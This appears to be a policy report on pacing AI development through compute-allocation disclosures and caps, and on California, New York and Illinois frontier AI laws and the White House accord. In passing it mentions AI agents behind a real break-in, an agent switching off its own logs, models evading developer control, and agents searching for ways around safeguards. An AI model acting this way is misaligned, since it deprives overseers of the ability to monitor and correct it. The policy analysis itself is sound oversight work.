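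The hours are not comparable until the company converts them, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest a unit such as the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose a company has H100s and a newer chip, and counts one hour on the newer chip as 2.5 hours on an H100. (The ratio and the hours here are invented.) Its log for two weeks might look like this, in millions of hours:

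| Use | H100 | Newer chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to improve capabilities | 5 | 18 | 50 |
| Everything else | 25 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Capabilities research took 50 million of the 80 million converted hours, or 62.5 percent. Without the conversion, its share would appear to be only 46 percent, or 23 million of 50 million hours, because the company does its research mostly on the better chips.

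The research share also depends on the ratio. It would be 59 percent at 2 to 1 and 66 percent at 3 to 1. No single ratio is correct, since a new chip may be three times as fast at one kind of job and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios, so outsiders can at least see whether two companies used the same ones.

Next, AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer. This covers experimenting with algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for any of these, such as having a coding agent write a training script. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

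### What a disclosure would contain

The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give one illustrative disclosure for a company developing AI at full speed and another for a company that has moved compute out of capabilities research:

| Use | Full speed | Paced |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
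| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capabilities share, which falls from 66 to 20 percent. (The 1 percent in the second row is that 20 percent minus the 19 percent in the first.) At full speed, the company uses 16 times as much compute for capabilities research as for research that barely affects capabilities, which includes most pure safety work. The paced company has more than twice as much compute to sell to customers, so it could recover some of the cost of slowing down if there were enough demand.

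Each report would also explain the method, estimate the error, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute under those labels really went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the true figure were 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent for a single sample, but 97 percent for six fresh samples over 12 weeks. Somebody would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from a short description.

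Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law already requires, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Executives facing real liability would probably order thorough internal checks before signing.

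Financial filings currently reveal much less than this. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October. More than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) found that the filing did not show how much Anthropic pays each of them. Anthropic also had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. An auditor would need such contracts to check that the log covered all the company's chips.

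### How much a cap would slow progress

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research in which labour and compute each contribute to software progress:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cut the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent, it would keep 30 percent of its research compute. With the same labour, software progress would continue at 58 percent of its old pace (0.30^0.45). But AI agents now do part of the labour, and their compute counts towards the cap too. If labour shrank as much as compute, progress would fall to 30 percent of its old pace.

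A cap on the share of compute used for research also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. If the company's total compute tripled each year, its research compute would return to its original amount after about 13 months, though it would still be far below what it would have been without the cap.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a shorter version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to make advanced AI safe, and would use the time to arrange something more lasting. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

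A year is also about as long as American companies could wait without losing their lead if Chinese companies did not slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

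Tadepalli's main claim gives some support for limiting compute. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive, and that counting that added compute separately reduces AI's share to less than half. If so, a limit on research compute would restrict one of the main causes of the acceleration.

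### Why most kinds of pacing need these accounts

Lifland argues that almost every proposal to slow AI, apart from switching off the chips, depends on knowing how companies use their compute. This includes rules that never mention compute. For example, a law requiring certain safeguards would have to stop a company from training or using models until the safeguards were in place. The company could break that rule by using chips that nobody was monitoring.

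An auditor would have to establish that the chips in view are doing what the company claims and that the company has no other chips doing something else. If a rule required a company to wait three months before using a new model in its own research, the auditor would have to check that no internal jobs ran the model during that time. The auditor would also have to distinguish internal from external use, because the company could otherwise have a customer do the same research with the model and pass back the results.

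The shares in a disclosure cover only the chips in a company's log. A company could report the use of all of them accurately and still leave a data centre out of the log. To check that the log is complete, auditors would need purchase records, cloud contracts or some way of locating chips. Lifland would require auditors to verify a full inventory of chips, so the proposal is more demanding than the name "allocation disclosure" suggests. A modest rule might not need this much. If lawmakers only wanted companies to test models before release, they could enforce that without knowing what every chip did.

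Companies could make a smaller disclosure almost immediately. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) calls on them to publish how much compute they used to train each model, a figure they already have. This would fill many of the gaps in Epoch AI's records, but it would leave out experiments, agents and models that are never released, where a company would do most of the work of automating AI research.

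### Unused software progress

If a government delays a large training run but lets research continue, researchers will keep finding better algorithms and better data. If those improvements double the value of each unit of compute every six months, a run delayed by six months would produce a model as good as one trained with twice the compute before the delay. The public would see no progress for half a year and then an unusually large jump.

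Lifland calls the stored-up improvements a "software overhang". Besides the sudden jump, there is a risk that someone will steal them or that they will spread to other developers in the meantime. This is the main reason Lifland wants to limit the compute used for research as well as for training.

The group's own model suggests that the difference is large. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that postponing a pre-training run by six weeks without stopping research would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

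These figures are forecasts from a model whose creators had to revise their expectations sharply in November. The predicted direction is more believable than the predicted number of days, because it follows from the research continuing.

A compute cap has a similar weakness. When it ends, chips that were serving customers can return to research almost immediately. *How to pace the US frontier* mentions this danger for long international agreements, during which a lot of compute could build up. Customers' contracts might slow the return, but a government that lifted a cap all at once could still cause the jump it had tried to avoid.

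### Conditional and unconditional pacing

Under unconditional pacing, a company faces the same limit whatever happens, such as a 10 percent cap on research compute for as long as AI is taking over AI research. Under conditional pacing, the limit applies only when something triggers it, such as a dangerous capability or a poor risk assessment. It could apply to one company but not another, or to the same company one week but not the next. As a middle course, officials could adjust a cap as they learned more, without setting the conditions in advance.

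The main argument for conditions is that slowing AI would mean giving up significant benefits. The think tank IFP points out that more advanced AI could bring economic growth and new cures for diseases, and that a decision to slow it down should not be taken lightly. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications.

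Anthropic's Dario Amodei also prefers conditions to a general cap. He would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He would also add a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors. He has committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

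The AI Futures Project accepts much of the case for conditions. In August it called limits based on outside assessments of risk its best guess at the ideal regime. A constant compute cap gains most of its time early, when models are less capable, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Unlike a compute cap, a limit based on risk would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method, or for withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

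But someone has to judge the risk, and companies will press the assessors to find it low. A government could also use a vague assessment to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can get a compute share wrong too, but that mistake is easier to prove. For these reasons the group now favours a cap, at least at first.

Legislators would still rely on a forecast to choose a cap of 10 percent rather than 40, but only when they set or revise the cap. A risk-based regime, by contrast, requires a new forecast for every model.

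Even people who want to slow AI disagree about the best limit. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would block internal deployment instead of reallocating compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) found caps about as good as a waiting period before deployment, or slightly better. Lifland and Dean would ideally have both, since a cap works immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) would combine limits on inputs such as compute with safety standards and direct limits on the speed of progress. He accepts that input limits are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them "fairly easy to game".

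### Where the accounts could mislead

Dean and Larsen share Leicht's worry about gaming. They argue that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have much more to gain from misreporting once a limit depended on the figures. As with other Goodhart effects, the figures could become less accurate without anyone lying, because a manager whose project might fit either category would have a reason to choose the uncapped one.

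Many projects could count as either safety or capabilities research. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count everything with any capabilities benefit as capabilities research, which leaves less room for relabelling. But a capped company would then have to choose between that project and one that only made its models more powerful, and might drop the safer one. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, had warned that ambiguous accounting could create loopholes in laws that use compute thresholds. Their seven principles also aim to avoid discouraging companies from reducing risks, so the strict definition may close a loophole but undermine that aim.

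The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company could still use that compute to improve capabilities, but it would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and could rise to 25 percent. However, companies would be reluctant to use their best production code in experiments they had to publish, so they might learn less about their real models from the research.

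Computing done outside the company is harder to see. A company can benefit from data that another firm generated with AI, from its customers' research, or from using a competitor's models. Under the August proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state explicitly that the company is not benefiting from outside computing in ways like these, so that a company concealing it would have to make a false statement rather than just leave it out.

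Auditors would also need access to company secrets, because a complete log of research jobs, with the code and data, shows everything a company is trying. Even the published shares could help competitors, who might notice when a company switched from small experiments to a large training run. Auditors who work inside the company could keep the log confidential, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how little the public might then learn about the auditors' reasoning. Some methods of inspecting the traffic between chips could also expose customers' conversations.

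Researchers are developing tools that could confirm what a chip is doing without revealing the details. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the tools are not ready to deploy. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access would be enough within one country, where the government can punish a company that deceives the auditors.

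Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. Whether that is good enough depends on what people use the figures for. If the error is 6 percent of all the company's compute, a reported research share of 64 percent could really be 70 percent, which would hardly change anyone's view of the company. Under a 15 percent cap, however, the true share could be 21 percent. The company would have 40 percent more research compute than the law allowed, and by Tadepalli's formula its software would improve 16 percent faster with the same labour, or 40 percent faster if labour grew in proportion. The cap would still have cut research compute by about two thirds from the 66 percent share in the full-speed example.

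A cap on all capabilities research would at least prevent the substitution that followed OpenAI's restriction on Astra, because work on every model would count towards the same total.

### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill that would require this kind of accounting. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The largest developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and serving customers. The bill would also cap the share they use for frontier research.

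Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. The bill covers a developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research, including staff pay, in the past 12 months. Becker said this would apply to the five companies moving fastest but did not name them.

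After any change to a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to wait for a set period before using the model to automate frontier research. In the meantime it could still train and test the model, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the percentage of the cap.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The cap and the waiting period take effect |
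| July 2027 | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services gains the power to impose other limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports becomes compulsory |

The office could, for example, require that a minimum share of compute be used to reduce risks, or further restrict the internal use of models that automate research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the office would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, and that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

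Nobody would have to verify the monthly reports for the first 18 months of the cap, although news reports describe them as independently verified. According to Lifland and colleagues, the regulator would also have no power to audit companies in that time. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had the same weakness, but it only asked companies questions. Under the California bill, a company's own unverified figures would determine whether it was breaking the law. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or an unspecified percentage of global annual revenue if that is higher. Those penalties might encourage accurate reporting, but a violation would be hard to prove without an audit.

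The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, so the conversion problem in the example above could arise. Two companies with identical research could report different shares, and a company with many types of chip would have more room to choose a favourable method. Requiring developers to use standard conversion ratios, or at least to publish their own, would help.

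Lifland and colleagues' biggest concern is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger models a company could use during the months-long wait. Companies could then do more of their research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues also worry that startups could do the research with a frontier company's models and pass on the results. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Even with that change, they expect the bill to gain about a year only under quite optimistic assumptions.

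Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses the bill in *RTFB*, but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now accepts that risk because self-improving AI could be less than a year away, so anyone who expects slower progress has less reason to support the bill.

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature has yet to consider the bill, and the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. Congress could also overrule it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though nobody has formally introduced it. If California's bill survives, legislators will still have to fill in the percentage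 for its cap. The estimate that a 15 percent cap would gain a year comes from a group that has advised one of the bill's sponsors.

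## California's frontier AI law and the rules modelled on it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and tell the state about risks from the models they use internally. It does not cap compute or forbid any release.

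Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its principles as "trust but verify". As the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote explains, companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies are then supposed to check their claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write later laws.

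### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 uses the same threshold as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, 10²⁶ operations. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, that took more than this to train. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which gives the law's text, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The text does not mention synthetic data, but the European count includes the operations used to generate it. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to generate training examples and 7 × 10²⁵ to train a model on them. The European total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, but the Californian total would probably be 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

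A frontier developer is a company that has at least started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A start-up that fine-tunes a competitor's very large model therefore seems to be exempt unless its own training passes the threshold. A large frontier developer also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including those of its affiliates. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers:

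| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | No | Yes |
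| Pay a fine for breaking these rules | No | Yes |

Revenue is a poor guide to how powerful a company's models are. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, sell almost nothing, and train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. When it released the model, it would have to publish its contact details, the languages the model supports and the model's intended uses, but nothing about how dangerous the model was. It wouldn't have to publish any of this if it never released the model.

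Legislators added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They later raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns.

### Where a catastrophe enters the law

A company can tell whether SB 53 applies to it from its training plans and its accounts, without predicting any disaster. But the duties themselves mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by an endpoint. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

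- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold applies to a "single incident", so if a model carried out ten separate cyberattacks that each did $200 million of damage, none would reach it, even though the total would be $2 billion. The high threshold also limits which events companies have to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

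SB 53 gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. Each large developer has to set its own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which requires at least a rough forecast. The legislature therefore did not have to agree on a forecast itself. Two companies whose estimates differed as much as those of Lohn's sceptics and worried group could set very different thresholds and both comply.

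### Promises that become binding

A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. The law does not set the capability thresholds or specify what must happen when a model crosses one. It requires the developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't.

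This gives companies a reason to promise little. If a company commits in its framework to test every model's hacking skills before internal use and restrict any model that scores above 60, an outsider with the records can easily tell whether it kept its word. If it commits to carry out appropriate evaluations, almost any evaluation would meet that commitment. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. More detail would make broken promises easier to prove, but it might also lead companies to make fewer of them.

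A company can also change its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it explained why.

### What the state learns about internal use

Large developers have to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and communicate in writing. Officials can learn from these summaries about models the public may never see, but at the current pace of AI progress, the summaries could go out of date quickly.

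The summaries also contain only the companies' own judgements. They need not include raw results, or figures such as the share of research that AI leads.

The summaries of internal risks are confidential, and only staff who need the information may see them. The law explicitly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this provision doesn't mention the summaries. The omission is odd, because the law is meant to produce evidence for future policy. The law also doesn't let the office order a company to stop using a model, even if a summary is alarming.

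### Who can blow the whistle

If a company's reports are misleading, its employees may be the only people who know. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

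The law gives covered employees strong protection. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

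But few people may qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models and notices an agent switching off its own logs might not be covered, because assessing such risks is not the engineer's job. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. That leaves a gap in protection for reporting dangers that break no rule, which may be common because SB 53 lets companies write most of the rules.

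The whistleblower section covers more models than the rest of the law. It applies to any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Whether anyone can check

According to the Carnegie report, "trust but verify" empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives them few ways to do so. It provides for no inspections, tests or audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers, and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

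The ban on misleading statements helps somewhat, though it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Companies can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish. They have to explain the redactions where possible and keep the original text for five years, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit. These requirements make it easier to prove a violation once somebody suspects one.

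The fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, while the European Union could fine it up to 3 percent, or $300 million. A company might still worry that a lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, obtain enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The report draws on useful experience, but it is not an outsider's assessment of the law, because it was largely the work of people close to the subject. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group now works at OpenAI.

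### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law close to California's. The original bill also covered some models based on their training costs, but the amended definitions from the New York State Senate use the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53.

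Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for large developers | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
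| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York's law is worded slightly more strictly than California's. A Californian framework describes how a company "approaches" each topic, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a New York framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks, can also make rules under the law, so it may be able to specify how much detail is enough. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the New York law lacks whistleblower protections.

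New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Illinois statement identifies the company's major owners and its contacts for officials. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for such a company. But both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show which companies accept that they meet both tests, even if they have never disclosed their training compute.

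The largest difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

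The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, but the law lets the company set its own thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. The auditor would catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but would not necessarily catch a poor choice of test. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state can also ask for the report, but the company may redact that copy too, much as Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

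It isn't clear who will do the work. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning what AI evaluators do and what can go wrong. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, could not keep up with new releases in 2026. California may soon need evaluators too, because a bill would place independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

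The three laws may affect the whole country. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

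OpenAI's support is less surprising given what the laws require. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. John Bailey defends this kind of rule in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to let companies choose their tests, but it doesn't justify California not checking whether they ran them.

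### Regulating companies instead of models

All three laws could become outdated in the same way as the European threshold. California's Department of Technology therefore has to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, although Epoch AI's wide error ranges show that outsiders often can't verify compute either.

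The department can only recommend changes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the legislature has to adopt them, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law. The yearly review also does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to decide on their own to reconsider its figures of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

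A bigger change would be to define coverage by the company instead of the model. Critics of SB 1047 objected to its fixed compute threshold for much the same reasons as critics of the European one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that Michigan's House Bill 4668 would instead use spending, covering any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

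Many of the most important precursors depend on the company as a whole, including how it protects its weights, how it allows agents to be used in research, and how it divides its compute. SB 53 partly reflects this by requiring frameworks to cover internal governance, but the framework applies only to the company's frontier models. If a large developer distilled one of them into a smaller, almost equally capable model, the smaller model could be exempt. A company-based law could cover both models, as well as any capability the company added with more inference or better tools. It would also cover the hypothetical laboratory with $3 billion and no sales, which a revenue test misses.

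Small developers would need a clear exemption from such a law. A start-up with six employees can't afford a compliance department, and uncertainty about whether a rule applies can be costly even if it turns out not to apply. A spending threshold works fairly well as an exemption, because a company that has spent $2 million in total knows without a lawyer that it is far below $100 million. Universities may need separate treatment because a large one can spend heavily on research without selling anything. New York already exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

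Any exemption for small companies also exempts the dangerous models they might make. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. Company-based coverage is therefore best suited to dangers that require enormous resources, such as automating AI research. It would do little about a cheap model that was good at hacking, and a compute threshold would probably miss that model too.

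### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *What's In A Name?*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. In December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors a month before they know exactly what standards the auditors should apply.

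The accord needs no compute or revenue test, because it applies to the companies that agreed to it. It also brings in auditors a year before the Illinois law does. But it doesn't bind developers that haven't signed, and those that have can break their promises without facing the fines in the state laws. The Illinois law also sets minimum conditions for an auditor's independence and access, which a company can't waive.

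The two approaches could reinforce each other. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards into its framework, and to follow that framework. If a company wrote its commitments under the accord into the framework, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking them.

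## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of incident reporting

Both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes early warning as one purpose of incident reports on high-risk uses of AI, because the reports can help authorities notice harmful patterns.

Near misses, in which safeguards fail but serious harm doesn't happen, are useful for the same reason. They are more common than disasters, so people can learn from many of them before a disaster occurs. But to use them as precursors, a regulator has to distinguish minor faults from events that came close to catastrophe, and nuclear regulators have a method for doing this.

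### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor's core. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that the program scores an event by the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had failed.

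Power plants must report certain faults and shutdowns. A national laboratory screens the reports and discards about 85 percent of them. For each of the rest, an analyst adjusts that plant's risk model to match what happened and calculates the score.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two emergency generators, each with a 2 percent chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 5 percent chance that the crew won't restore power in time to protect the core. These invented figures assume that the generators fail independently. If both generators are in working order when the storm hits, the probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 in 100,000. If one is already broken, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The same storm scores 50 times higher at the plant with the broken generator.

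An analyst can also score a fault that never caused any trouble. If the generator was broken for a month, and the chance of losing the grid in any month is 0.25 percent, the fault increased the probability of core damage by about 2.5 in a million. That is enough to count as a precursor:

| Score of at least | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the commission reports to Congress |

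The most recent significant precursor in the 2024 document dates from 2002. At the Davis-Besse plant, cracked nozzles had leaked and the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated. Debris could also have clogged the emergency cooling system's sump, which collects water for reuse, and the system's high-pressure pumps might not have worked properly. The analysts considered all these faults together and calculated a score of 6 in 1,000. The core was never damaged, but the commission could tell Congress roughly how close the plant had come to core damage.

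### Why AI has no comparable model

The score can only be as accurate as the model of the plant. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can lose its cooling, and they have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Even so, the commission did not finish adding earthquakes to all the models until December 2017, and in 2024 most still left out fires or floods inside the plant.

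Nobody has such a model for AI. There is no agreed list of the steps that lead from a break-in to mass casualties or a loss of human control, and no failure rate for any step. Companies also replace their models every few months, so data about one may be of little use for judging the next. Unlike a broken pump, an AI agent may search for a way around a new barrier. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, as in the generator example, could therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

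Every score in the nuclear program is a forecast of the endpoint, so the program does not avoid forecasting. It works because people who disagree about nuclear power can still agree on how often a generator fails. If Lohn's sceptics and worried group scored the same AI incident, each group's score would probably reflect its original view of catastrophe.

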